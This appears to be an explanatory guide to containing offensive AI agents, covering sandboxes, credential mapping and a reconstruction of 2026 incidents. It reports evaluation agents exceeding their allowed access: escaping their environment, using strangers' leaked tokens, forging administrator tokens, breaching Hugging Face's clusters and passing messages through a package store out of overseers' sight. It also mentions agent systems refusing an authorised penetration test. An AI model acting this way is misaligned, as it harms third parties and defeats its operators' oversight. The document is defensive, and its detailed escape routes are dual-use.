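# Running Offensive AI Agents Near Real Credentials, Shared Machines and Production Systems

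## Offensive AI agents and the environments they run in

An offensive AI agent is an AI model with tools that plans and carries out attacks on computer systems over many steps, with little or no human direction. Companies and public institutes run such agents legitimately to measure what a model could do in an attacker's hands and to find weak points in a network at its owner's request. In both cases, much of the risk depends on where the agent runs. The same agent with the same instructions can do little harm when it attacks a fictional company from an otherwise empty machine, but a great deal when it runs on a machine that holds working passwords or also runs a company's payroll.

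### The parts of an agent

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes the standard agent as a language model, tools the model can call, and "scaffolding", the software that structures the exchange between them. The tools let the model do more than produce text, such as run a command on a computer.

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built several such agents and published the design in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*. Each agent had one tool for terminal commands and another for short Python programs. A prompt gave it a role, a goal and a few constraints, such as not browsing the host machine's files. The agent worked in a loop in which the model chose an action, the scaffolding ran it, and the model read the output before choosing again. A growing set of notes served as memory. The loop ended when the agent found the answer, gave up or reached 50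 rounds.

A constraint in a prompt influences what the model does, but any command the model issues can still run unless the environment blocks it.

An offensive agent also doesn't need purpose-built software. Bouchari and colleagues gave the same 30 exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding assistant, and it solved 19, as many as their best specialised design. The choice of model mattered more than the design of the software around it. In their simplest design, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 9 exercises and the newer GPT-5 solved 19. An organisation that lets a coding assistant run commands on its machines already has most of an offensive agent, and only the instruction to attack is missing.

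Some designs divide the work among several agents, which may separately plan, explore, attack and check results. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) notes that these designs differ from single agents in their trust boundaries and in how their parts communicate. In practice, whoever hosts them may be running several processes that act at once and share their findings.

### Capability evaluations and penetration tests

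A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, often before its release. A common exercise is the capture-the-flag task, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The evaluator gives the model a fictional scenario and hides a piece of secret information, the "flag", on another machine in the network. The model has to break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can. This makes scoring simple, since an agent that produces the flag has almost certainly got in. The target is also disposable. In the exercises that Bouchari and colleagues used, each target was a small, deliberately vulnerable web application that they could start afresh for every run.

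These tasks leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It added that even these tasks test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which its *Incident Report* (2026) defines as controlled, simulated networks that mimic real systems.

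The most demanding of these so far is Zero Energy, described in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It simulates the hardened network of a research company, and its builders planted no route to compromise. The agent starts with network access but no login credentials, and its only objective is to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, did so in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The range had automated protection but no human defenders, so the result does not show that the model could evade a competent security team. The builders had also misconfigured a router, which gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI intended and shows that even a specialist institute can be wrong about what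 an agent can reach in an environment it built.

A penetration test instead seeks to find and exploit weaknesses in a particular organisation's systems, with the owner's permission, so that the owner can repair them. The owner sets the test scope, meaning the systems the testers may touch and the actions they may take. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten human professionals test a large university's live computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. Their own system, ARTEMIS, directed up to eight sub-agents at once. It found nine valid vulnerabilities and outscored nine of the ten professionals.

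Some tests fall between these two settings. AISI spent two weeks using models to look for misconfigurations in a staging version of its own research platform, where changes are tried before they go live. The models found several real faults, which AISI's staff fixed. If a staging version closely matches the live system, its owner can learn a good deal from such tests without exposing the live system to an agent.

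The distinction between an evaluation and a penetration test matters when someone asks for permission to run an agent. An evaluation can usually use made-up secrets and a target that nobody needs, so a real password or a live system nearby requires an explanation. A penetration test often has to involve real passwords and live systems because the owner wants to examine them.

### Why evaluators switch off safeguards

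Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous use. They may also monitor what the model does or have a second model review risky actions. Evaluators commonly remove some of these protections to measure what the model is able to do, because a model that refuses a task scores zero, the same as a model that cannot do it.

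In the university test, two of the agent systems that Lin and colleagues tried, Claude Code and a penetration-testing system called MAPTA, refused the task and reported nothing. MAPTA was running on GPT-5. ARTEMIS did not refuse when it ran on the same model, and a little over half of the 11 vulnerabilities it reported were valid. Judging GPT-5 by MAPTA's result alone would have badly underestimated the model. The difference also shows that a model's refusals depend on the software around it, so they are a poor substitute for a barrier in the environment.

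Developers need the higher figure to decide what protection a model requires before release. OpenAI gives this reason in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and Anthropic gives much the same one. A developer cannot count on its filters staying in place once people can download a model and alter it.

"Safeguards off" can mean different things, so whoever approves a run should ask which safeguards are off. In the evaluations that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, the models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training.

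Removing an agent's safeguards can remove limits on its behavior as well as filters. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure during a cyber evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Without these, the environment has to confine the agent. Anthropic wrote that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

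Containment failed in 2026 when agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted on real systems. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called OpenAI's testing "totally normal". In his view, the difference was that the models had become capable enough for a failed evaluation to affect real systems.

### Two jobs on one machine

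A company might run two workloads (programs or jobs) on one machine. One is an offensive agent under evaluation. The other is the payroll job, which reads salary records each month, calculates everyone's pay and sends the payments to the bank. The machine is a shared host, and the payroll job is the agent's neighbouring workload.

The agent works inside a container, an isolated process environment with its own files. Often only the agent's commands run there, while the model runs on its developer's servers. The container serves as a sandbox, an environment meant to confine what runs inside it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that when the model uses a tool, the action takes place in the sandbox, which limits the model's access to outside systems.

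The agent and the payroll system run in separate containers but share a kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls each process's access to memory, files and devices. If a flaw in the kernel lets the agent escape its container, the agent may gain control of the whole machine, including payroll.

A virtual machine gives stronger separation. It is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it apart from other virtual machines on the same hardware. If the company moves the agent into a separate virtual machine, the agent can use the same kernel flaw to gain control of only that machine. It would need another weakness, for instance in the hypervisor, to reach payroll directly. Operators can combine containers and virtual machines, as OpenAI did by running test containers inside a parent virtual machine.

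A larger company would spread its workloads over a cluster, a group of machines managed together, usually by software called Kubernetes. The software starts workloads and moves them between machines, so anyone who gains full administrative control of it can reach payroll whichever machine it runs on.

The payroll job also needs credentials, one for the salary database and another for the bank. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity, and its permissions are what it allows the holder to do. Both payroll credentials are real because systems outside the exercise accept them. The password to an invented company's mail server is not a real credential unless someone has reused it elsewhere.

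Egress is the network traffic that leaves an environment, together with the routes open to it. Evaluators disagree about how much to allow. Dan Lahav, who runs the testing company Irregular, argues in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that a useful measurement needs conditions as close as possible to the real threat, and has suggested controlled internet access for certain models. AISI long gave agents open access in some cyber tests, partly to let them download tools. It had tightened those controls by October 2026, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then ran Zero Energy with the internet off, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result suggests that testers can still learn a great deal from a sealed range,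 although not how an agent would use the open internet.

### What the agent does with a key

The two workloads differ most in how they handle things nobody meant them to use. Suppose an engineer left a key to the company's file store in a folder both can read. The payroll program opens only the files named in its code, so the key could sit there for years without effect. An agent told to break in will probably search the folder and try to find out what the key opens.

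An agent that uses a stray key is doing its job competently. Lin and colleagues list the reuse of stolen credentials among the ways most real breaches happen, so an agent that ignored stray keys would test a network poorly. The company therefore cannot assume the key is safe just because no task requires it.

Even agents with harmless goals sometimes try credentials they were not given. According to OpenAI, in May 2026 an agent in a training run could not find a protein database file it needed, so it tried an access token that someone had exposed on the internet. Operators should expect such behaviour from an agent instructed to attack.

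### Changing one feature at a time

In the safest version of the example, the agent has a machine to itself and payroll runs elsewhere. The agent attacks an invented company on a simulated network that uses made-up passwords and has no route to outside systems. If the agent destroys the network, the evaluator loses a measurement and some money, then rebuilds the network and starts again.

Now the engineer puts the key to the company's real file store in the agent's container, perhaps so the agent can fetch its tools. If any route to the store is open, the agent can read, change or delete whatever the key's permissions allow, and rebuilding the range will not restore the changed or deleted files. The key may also end up in the run's logs, where it remains usable until someone revokes it.

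Next, suppose payroll is moved back onto the machine. An agent that breaks out of its container could now read salaries, alter payments or take the bank credential, so the blast radius (everything an intruder can read, change or stop from a compromised component) is larger. Even without breaking out, an agent with no limits on its memory and processing power could slow the machine so much that salaries aren't paid on time.

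Finally, the company replaces the invented target with its own network, as in a penetration test. The target is now a production system, meaning a live system that real users, data or services depend on, so the agent can cause harm even if it stays within the test scope. Lin and colleagues warn that a large network scan can degrade critical services and that some database attacks can destroy data. A researcher therefore watched their agents at all times, ready to end the session, while one of the university's IT staff monitored the network.

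## Estimating how far a compromise can spread

The payroll example had so few parts that anyone could work out its blast radius by eye, but most real networks have too many. One service stores a password for another, two programs share a machine, or one program runs whatever code another sends it. An agent can follow a chain of these links to systems far from where it started. Before approving a run, someone has to find out where those chains lead, usually by drawing them.

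### Drawing the map

A team can estimate the blast radius by listing its machines, containers, services, user accounts and data stores, then drawing an arrow from one component to another wherever control of the first gives access to the second. The first may hold a credential that the second accepts, or it may be the host on which the second runs. There may also be a trust relation, meaning that the second acts on whatever the first supplies. The blast radius includes everything the team can reach by following the arrows from the agent's container, however many steps away.

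In the payroll company example, the agent's container holds a stray key, and payroll runs on the same machine. We now add that payroll downloads the latest copy of its program from the company's file store before each monthly run.

| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's container | File store | The stray key opens it |
| Agent's container | Host | The container uses the host's kernel, which may have a flaw |
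| Host | Payroll | Whoever controls the host controls everything running on it |
| File store | Payroll | Payroll runs the program that the store supplies |
| Payroll | Salary database and bank | Payroll holds a credential for each |

Moving payroll to another machine removes the third arrow, but the agent can still reach the bank credential. It can use the key to alter payroll's program in the file store, and at the end of the month payroll will run the altered copy, which can then use the credential. The owner also has to remove the key or limit it to read access.

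Even a read-only key is safe only if the files it opens are harmless to read. If one of them contains a password, the agent can also get into whatever that password opens. It helps to label each arrow in the diagram with what it permits (reading, changing or stopping) and to treat permission to read a credential as permission to use it.

Maps tend to go wrong when people draw the network they meant to build. Login histories, lists of each machine's administrators and the permissions attached to each key are a better basis than a design document because they also record the mistakes. The map also has to allow for changes during the run. If an engineer logs in to the agent's host with an administrator's account to see why a run has stalled, a usable credential may stay behind and open a new path from that host.

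Parallel agents count as one intruder if they can exchange anything. OpenAI found that its agents passed stolen credentials to agents in other runs, which then used them. A map of how far a compromise can spread then has to start from every agent's container at once.

The finished map is also a guide to breaking in, so it should be kept somewhere the agent cannot read it.

### The identity snowball

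Security researchers had drawn graphs of this kind before, usually to find routes to a few machines they already knew were valuable. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) instead asked how much of an organisation an intruder could take over from an arbitrary starting point. They called this spread an identity snowball attack.

A compromise can spread between machines because users log in once and stay logged in. When Alice enters her password in the morning, the organisation's identity service gives her machine a ticket that lets it act on her behalf for the rest of the day. An intruder who controls the machine can also use the ticket. If Alice is an administrator on other machines, the intruder can take those over, find more people logged in there and use their tickets too. This works even when the identity service is behaving as designed.

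The graph in *Heat-ray* has four kinds of arrow. A machine points to each account that has logged in to it, an account points to the groups it belongs to, and accounts and groups point to the machines they administer. Microsoft researchers built the graph from eight and a half days of records from one large organisation in March 2007. It covered 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts and had about 4.5 million arrows.

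They then randomly picked 1,000 machines that somebody had logged in to, and followed the arrows from each. From 981 of them, an intruder could reach more than 1,000 other machines. The researchers withheld exact counts above 1,000 for confidentiality, so the true reach may have been much greater.

That result pessimistically assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, so an intruder who waits will eventually catch every login in the records. Dunagan and colleagues also tested the assumption most favourable to the defender, that no login recurs and every ticket disappears immediately after use. Starting from 100 random machines, the median intruder still compromised more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

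Their software also proposed arrows to remove, and a person accepted or rejected each proposal based on whether people could still do their jobs without that arrow. The first round of 78 accepted changes cut the number of dangerous starting points from 981 to 453. Some machines had granted administrative permissions to groups with thousands of members, and a few automated scripts had been logging in to many machines with a powerful account. After ten rounds, 41 dangerous starting points remained, a reduction of 96%, though the researchers measured this on the graph and not in a live network. Finding the changes took less than three hours.

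Simpler rules did much worse. Restricting powerful accounts to one machine each left 776 dangerous starting points out of 1,000, and removing administrative permissions from the groups with the widest reach left 503. Applying both rules left about 240. Each rule is applied to one account or group at a time, so it can miss an ordinary account that connects two large parts of a network. For the same reason, listing the most powerful accounts near an agent is a poor substitute for following the arrows in the graph.

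This evidence comes from one organisation and is old by the standards of computing. The graph also leaves out software flaws, which would add arrows for any intruder able to exploit them. But the study's central finding has held up. In 2009 the researchers knew of no identity snowball attack on the internal network of a large enterprise. SpecterOps (2025), a security company, describes one by a group known as Storm-0501. The intruders repeatedly stole credentials and moved between machines until they controlled the organisation's central identity system, then crossed into its cloud services. SpecterOps argues that tools for managing access could not have prevented this, because they track explicitly granted permissions and miss the paths those permissions form in combination. The company sells software for mapping such paths, but the poor results of the simpler rules in *Heat-ray* also support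 its argument.

### Possible reach, likely reach and value

Following every arrow shows the possible reach, which is everything an agent could get to if each step succeeded, and it is usually alarming. The likely reach also accounts for how probable each step is. The value of what the agent could reach needs a separate estimate, because a thousand disposable test machines may be worth less than one key used to sign a company's software.

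If the agent's possible reach includes a bank credential, the approver should ask the owner to remove a link on the route to it rather than rely on an estimate that the route is unlikely to be used. The likely reach is more useful for deciding which repairs to make first when there is time for only a few. The people who own the data or depend on the service have to judge the value of each asset, because reading a database may do little harm even when altering it would be ruinous.

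Likelihood is the hardest part to estimate, and experience with human intruders can mislead because people get bored and skip routes that look unpromising. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that AI agents can test many more paths than a human attacker and replace failed ones faster. An obscure credential in an old configuration file therefore deserves a high probability of being used if an agent can read the file.

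When nobody can put a sensible number on a step, a good approach, borrowed from *Heat-ray*, is to calculate the compromise's reach twice, once with every doubtful step included and once with all of them removed. If the reach is unacceptable even without the doubtful steps, the owner has to change the environment, and a more accurate estimate would not alter that decision.

### An illustrative calculation

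The numbers in this example are invented. They show how credentials and shared hosts combine.

In a hypothetical large network, each service stores credentials for two others. Each credential is usable with probability 0.3, because some have expired and firewalls block the use of others. An agent that compromises one service can then open 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 more on average, each of those opens another 0.6, and so on. The expected total, counting the first service, is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 services.

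The estimate so far assumes that compromising a service never gives the agent control of its host. Suppose instead that each host runs four services and that compromising one gives the agent control of the host with probability *q*. If it gains control, it also gets the other three services and the credentials stored in them. Each service the agent enters with a credential therefore gives it 1 + 3*q* services on average, including the first. Each of these lets it enter an average of 0.6 more on other hosts, so each entry by credential leads to an average of 0.6 × (1 + 3*q*) further entries instead of 0.6.

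| Chance that a service yields its host (*q*) | Further services opened by credential, per service entered that way | Expected total of compromised services |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | about 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | limited only by the size of the estate |

The middle column passes 1 when *q* is about 0.22. Below that value, each wave of compromises is smaller on average than the last, and the spread dies out. Above it, the waves grow, and only the size of the estate limits the expected spread.

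The jump from 6 to 40 comes from a change in *q* of 0.1, and nobody can estimate the chance of a container escape that precisely. An owner whose estate seems to be just below the threshold therefore has no good reason to feel safe.

Outcomes also vary widely around these averages. With *q* at 0.5, the spread still dies out on its own about 49% of the time, because the first few credentials happen not to work. In the other cases, it reaches much of the estate. A trial in which the compromise didn't spread is therefore weak evidence about how far it will spread in the next run.

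The owner can use the same arithmetic to compare repairs. With *q* at 0.5, giving each service its own host brings the expected total back to 2.5. Keeping the shared hosts but removing one of the two credentials from every service lowers the middle figure to 0.75 and gives an expected total of 10. Doing both brings the expected total down to about 1.4.

The estimate assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, that the estate is so large that the arrows never lead back to a service the agent already has, and that nobody responds. In a small estate the arrows soon lead back, so the figures are too high. They are also too high if a defender cuts the agent off. Dependence between steps can cause a larger error, because a flaw in one program is present in every copy of it, and an agent that can open one copy can probably open them all.

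Administrative access is also spread far less evenly in real IT estates than in this one. In the 2007 records, most accounts administered few machines, but a small number administered a great many. How far a compromise spreads may so depend less on the average than on whether the agent comes across one of those few accounts.

### Inside Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation called ExploitGym. The evaluation tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. By the time they attacked it, they had left OpenAI's environment through a flaw in a shared package store, found Hugging Face users' tokens exposed in public, and taken over a third party's container to use as a base.

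Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs how the agents got in and moved between systems. Its summary, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of them to 11 July.

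OpenAI's agents got in through a Hugging Face service that processes datasets uploaded by users, so it had to open files from strangers. The programs that process the datasets, called workers, ran in containers on a production cluster and held working credentials. One flaw let an attacker use a specially made dataset to obtain files from inside a worker, including some of those credentials. A second flaw let text in a dataset's configuration run as code. OpenAI reports that its agents had run code on 41 workers by the end.

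The invented example assumed that each step succeeds or fails independently. Here the workers shared a flaw, so once the agents had a reliable way to exploit it on one worker, they could use it on the others.

The next boundary was between the worker and its node, the machine it ran on. The cloud provider offers a service that gives each machine temporary credentials. The workers' containers could reach that service, so an agent could identify itself to the cluster as the machine. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* explains that the agent then requested new credentials for a storage driver, the software that attaches disks, and the cluster issued them through a documented function. The driver had permission to create containers anywhere in the cluster. The agent used it to create one with access to the node's files, which gave it root, or full administrative control, on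 the node.

The compromise spread across eleven Hugging Face nodes, according to trackr.live. OpenAI reports "at least one". The figures are compatible, and Hugging Face was better placed to count its own machines.

A node's credentials gave direct access to only part of the cluster. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two OpenAI models involved, obtained temporary node credentials through another worker. The credentials let the agent read information about that node and its workload, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

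A map would show no arrow from the node to the secrets, but it would show one from the node to the storage driver, and from there the other agent got much further. Anyone who had tested the node's credential by asking for the secrets would have been refused and might have concluded that the secrets were safe. The refusal did limit one agent, but it showed only that the direct route was blocked.

The cluster's secrets let the compromise spread further. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agent read a single stored object containing 136 production keys at 20:23 UTC on 11 July. An hour later, it used a stolen key to join one of the compromised nodes to Hugging Face's virtual private network, which connects the company's own devices. The agents also found a private signing key that they could use to issue their own identity tokens. A diagram of possible spread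 should have an arrow from such a key to every system that trusts it, although trackr.live points out that some of those systems may make further checks and reject a correctly signed token.

Encrypting the stored secrets made no difference at this stage. As trackr.live explains, the cluster decrypts a secret for anyone with permission to read it, so encryption on disk protects against a stolen disk but not against an attacker who has that permission.

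The most damaging credential belonged to a connector in a tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. Late on 11 July an agent read this credential and used it to list about 54 cluster destinations. Several clusters shared the credential, and noze reports that a mistake in setting up its account had given it full administrative permissions. A map based on the intended design would have greatly understated the access it gave.

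The accounts differ on how much control the agents gained. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as trackr.live quotes it, the agent gained administrative control of two clusters within one second. OpenAI describes administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and a privileged container in another. In either case, the 54 destinations indicate how far the agents might have spread, not how many clusters they captured.

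According to OpenAI, it took under 13 hours to go from running code in a single worker to having administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters. An owner who started mapping their systems only after an alert would struggle to finish before an intruder that fast gained such access.

On 12 July the agents also used the VPN from their outside base, and noze says they reached 181 enrolled devices. Hugging Face protected its source code partly by restricting access at the network level, but such a restriction doesn't stop an attacker who has credentials for joining the network. The agents got past it with the stolen VPN credentials, and over the course of the intrusion they downloaded four private code repositories.

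On 13 July they altered a private repository and proposed merging the change, which triggered an automated build that sent a signal out to the network. The change never reached a release or a production system. According to trackr.live, one of the few defenses that worked was a rule, enforced at runtime, that blocked malicious edits to the build scripts.

After the first break-in, nearly every step used a credential that some system was built to accept or a permission that someone had already granted. A check only for unpatched software would have found the initial entry point but missed most of the steps that followed. The graph in *Heat-ray*, which contained only logins, memberships and administrative permissions, would have been closer to what happened, but it would still have needed arrows for the machines' own identities and for the containers they hosted.

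### What the agents took

The agents could have accessed much more than they did. According to Hugging Face's summary, which Schneier quotes, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym and a related set of tests called CyberGym. Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets, hosted applications or packages. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about search queries. They also read an internal database but, according to noze, never wrote to it.

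OpenAI reports that one of the agents used a forged token on 12 July to download a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account, and that another copied a 16 MB private archive into a public dataset in encrypted form. Such copies can remain after the intrusion ends, so a damage assessment has to cover more than the systems the agents entered.

Some of the reassuring findings establish less than they seem to. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of bulk extraction in the reviewed logs does not establish that no data was taken. The agents also had permission to write to source code, although no altered package shipped. The findings come from Hugging Face and OpenAI, and noze observed in July that no independent forensic investigation had yet confirmed them. Still, the two companies worked from different records and agree on the main course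 of events.

The modest loss is little evidence of how well Hugging Face's internal barriers worked, because the agents wanted the answers to a test and took what looked like them. An intruder who wanted customers' private models could have started from the same administrative permissions and signing key. It would be a mistake for an approver to use the five datasets to estimate the losses from a comparable compromise in the future.

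### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July while the company was still assessing the effect on customers, lists the first repairs. The company closed the paths through which datasets could run code, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also introduced faster alerts to its staff and stricter admission controls (the rules for what may start on a cluster). noze reports that the company later blocked containers across the cluster from reaching the service that hands out a machine's credentials.

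Some of these repairs remove more routes from the map than others. Fixing the flaws in dataset processing removes the entrance that the agents used, but another flaw in the same software could replace it. The block on machine credentials removes the arrow from any worker to its node's identity, whatever flaw an intruder uses to get into the worker. Stricter admission controls can also remove the arrow from cluster permissions to control of a host, if they reject requests for containers with access to the host's files.

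Replacing a stolen credential is necessary, but it removes no arrow by itself, because a new connector credential with the old permissions would give access to the same clusters. A stronger repair is to give the connector a separate credential for each cluster, which no other cluster accepts and which has only the permissions the connector needs there. A thief who read one of these credentials would then have access to one cluster and would have to find another way into the next.

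## Deciding which credentials the agent can use

The credential that did the most damage at Hugging Face had far more permissions than its job required. An approver can keep such a credential away from the agent before a run starts. If the approver begins by asking for a list of the credentials the agent will have, the list will usually be incomplete because it covers only what people deliberately gave the agent.

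### How an agent comes to have a credential

People give the agent some credentials for the task. It inherits others from its machine or from the person who started it, finds more during the run, and in the worst case creates its own.

Issued credentials are the easiest to control. If the payroll company wants to know what a dishonest employee could reach in its file store, it can open an account for an invented employee and give the agent the password. Someone at the company has chosen that account's permissions and knows when to close it.

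An agent can inherit credentials that nobody chose to give it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a coding agent normally runs commands with the permissions of the person who started it. Its sandbox often receives that person's keys too, whether or not the task needs them, through configuration files or environment variables (settings that a program passes to the programs it starts). A sandbox that stays in use for weeks also collects credentials from earlier jobs. The machine may have its own identity, as Hugging Face's did. If the agent uses a hosted model, its software needs a real key to pay for that model, even when every password on the target is made up.

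The agent may find further credentials in what it reads, such as a database password in an old script on the target or a token that a stranger posted online.

An agent usually has to steal a signing key to create credentials. Many systems accept any token with a valid signature, so whoever has the key can write a token that names any user and grants any permissions. On 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents stole such a key from the company's package store and made themselves an administrator's token. Six days later, agents running on a different model found key material left over from the first theft and used it to make another. They didn't need to keep their access to the store, because they could make a new administrator's token whenever they wanted one.

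An inventory of issued credentials can therefore be accurate and still badly understate the agent's authority. Suppose the payroll company's inventory lists only the invented employee's login, which can read a single folder. The engineer who starts the run has an administrator's key to the company's file store in a configuration file, and the container receives a copy. The folder that the login can read contains an old script with the salary database's password. The agent has authority over the file store and the salary records, and neither appears in the inventory.

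A better inventory starts from the environment. Someone can set up the sandbox exactly as for the run, but without the agent, and search it for anything that looks like a credential. They can then check what each credential permits and look for more credentials in whatever it gives them access to read. This will still miss credentials the agent could find on the internet.

### Credentials that strangers left in public

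OpenAI's agents found such credentials several times in 2026. On 26 May, agents in a research workload with some internet access found six publicly leaked Hugging Face user tokens. They used the tokens to create a repository, and one agent then set up a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service to relay web traffic. The relay was working within an hour of the agents' first write to the site. An account on a service that runs its users' programs can therefore serve as an egress route. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the intrusion in July.

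On 9 July, agents searching a public archive of pasted text found a leaked login for another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They made their first upload with it 45 minutes later and used the account until 13 July to store stolen credentials and attack files. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and checked that they had write access. Write access mattered because the attack on Hugging Face's workers began with an uploaded dataset.

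The total number of accounts is less clear. Digital Trends reported that the agents entered four external accounts with exposed credentials. OpenAI's later technical report describes the one at Organization 1 in detail and calls it the most notable case outside Hugging Face.

The agents obtained these credentials without breaching the services that issued them, because users had exposed their own tokens. The services then accepted the tokens as designed. An approver can't prevent this by cleaning up the test environment, and the test's owner has no right to authorise the use of a stranger's account. The dependable protection is to give the agent no network route to the place where the credential is posted or to the service that accepts it. A company can also search the internet for its own leaked tokens and revoke them, which protects the company but not the other people whose tokens an agent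 might find.

### Least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

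The principle of least privilege is hard to apply to an offensive agent because nobody knows in advance what access the job requires. One solution is to define the job by the question the test should answer. An evaluation's target needs no real credentials. A penetration test is often meant to show what a particular kind of intruder could do, so the agent should start with the access that intruder would have, such as an ordinary employee's login. Giving it an administrator's key would probably produce more findings, but they would not show what that intruder could do.

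Four properties largely determine how dangerous a credential is. The table shows a good and a bad setting for each, using the payroll company's test of its file store as the example.

| Property | Good setting | Bad setting |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Read one folder of test files | Read and change the whole store |
| Lifetime | Expires when the run ends | Lasts a year or never expires |
| Number of holders | One run | Every run and the engineers who maintain them |
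| Power to create further credentials | None | Can add users, issue tokens or read a signing key |

Permissions limit what a single credential can do directly. At Hugging Face, one machine's credentials had narrow permissions, so an agent could not use them to read the cluster's stored secrets. The approver should judge a credential by the permissions the system enforces, not by the account's name or stated purpose.

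A credential's lifetime matters because credentials end up in places that nobody watches. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* mentions logs, test artifacts and reports of findings. Suppose a team starts 200 runs a day and each leaves one token in a log. If the tokens last a year, the logs will eventually contain about 73,000 working tokens at any time, compared with about eight if they last an hour. On 9 July, agents obtained tokens from OpenAI's package store that were valid for a year, far longer than an evaluation run needs.

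If a credential has only one holder, a log entry shows who used it, and the owner can revoke it without stopping anyone else's work. Neither is true when many runs share one credential, as OpenAI's runs did for its package store. Agents can also share credentials with each other, because an ordinary token works for anyone who has a copy. The agent that found the 14 Hugging Face tokens posted them where agents in other evaluations could pick them up.

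Giving a credential a short lifetime may not help if the agent can use it to create other credentials. On 26 June, OpenAI's agents used a flaw in the package store to exchange a weak credential for an administrator's token. Within thirteen minutes they had used the token to create an administrator account that would outlast it, so a one-hour expiry would not have prevented this.

### Why permission to read can be enough

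A read-only credential also gives access to anything whose password is in the files it can read. At Hugging Face, an agent first got a production worker to return its own files at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By 05:04, working credentials for Hugging Face's production systems were on the agents' message board. The agents didn't run their first command on a worker until 16:07, eleven hours later.

In a similar incident inside OpenAI on 19 July, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 entries in the company's store of secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Reading the entries didn't change them, so a check for altered data would have found nothing wrong.

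Read access is safest when it is limited to a short list of files that someone has checked for secrets. Environment variables, logs, backups and old versions of source code are all likely to contain secrets. If an account can view everything, perhaps because someone once needed it for reporting, an agent using it may find the credentials for an administrator's account.

### Why misuse of a valid credential is hard to see

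When a system accepts a password, it has checked only the password, not who typed it. Its log then shows an authorised account taking permitted actions, so software that looks for malicious programs or repeated failed logins raises no alert.

Credential misuse is recognizable by its context, such as an unusual time, place or sequence of actions. Context is a weak signal for the accounts an agent is likely to have. Automated accounts already make many requests at all hours, so an agent's speed doesn't stand out, and an account created for a test has no history to compare against.

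OpenAI gave its agents credentials for downloading software, and the agents used them to pass messages to one another through the package store. The credentials also allowed the agents to write files, so they could create the first message board without exploiting a vulnerability. An internal team noticed some of this activity around 26 May, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still didn't know what it meant. On 19 July, an alert about unusual requests to identity services finally led OpenAI to the intrusion.

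Least privilege makes such misuse easier to detect. If a credential is issued for one run and one folder, any other use is suspicious, and a simple rule can flag it. A decoy credential gives a clearer signal because no legitimate program uses it. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems. In an offensive run, decoys belong outside the test scope, for instance on the machine that hosts the sandbox. The agent is supposed to try passwords it finds on the target, so a decoy there would cause false alarms.

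### The confused deputy

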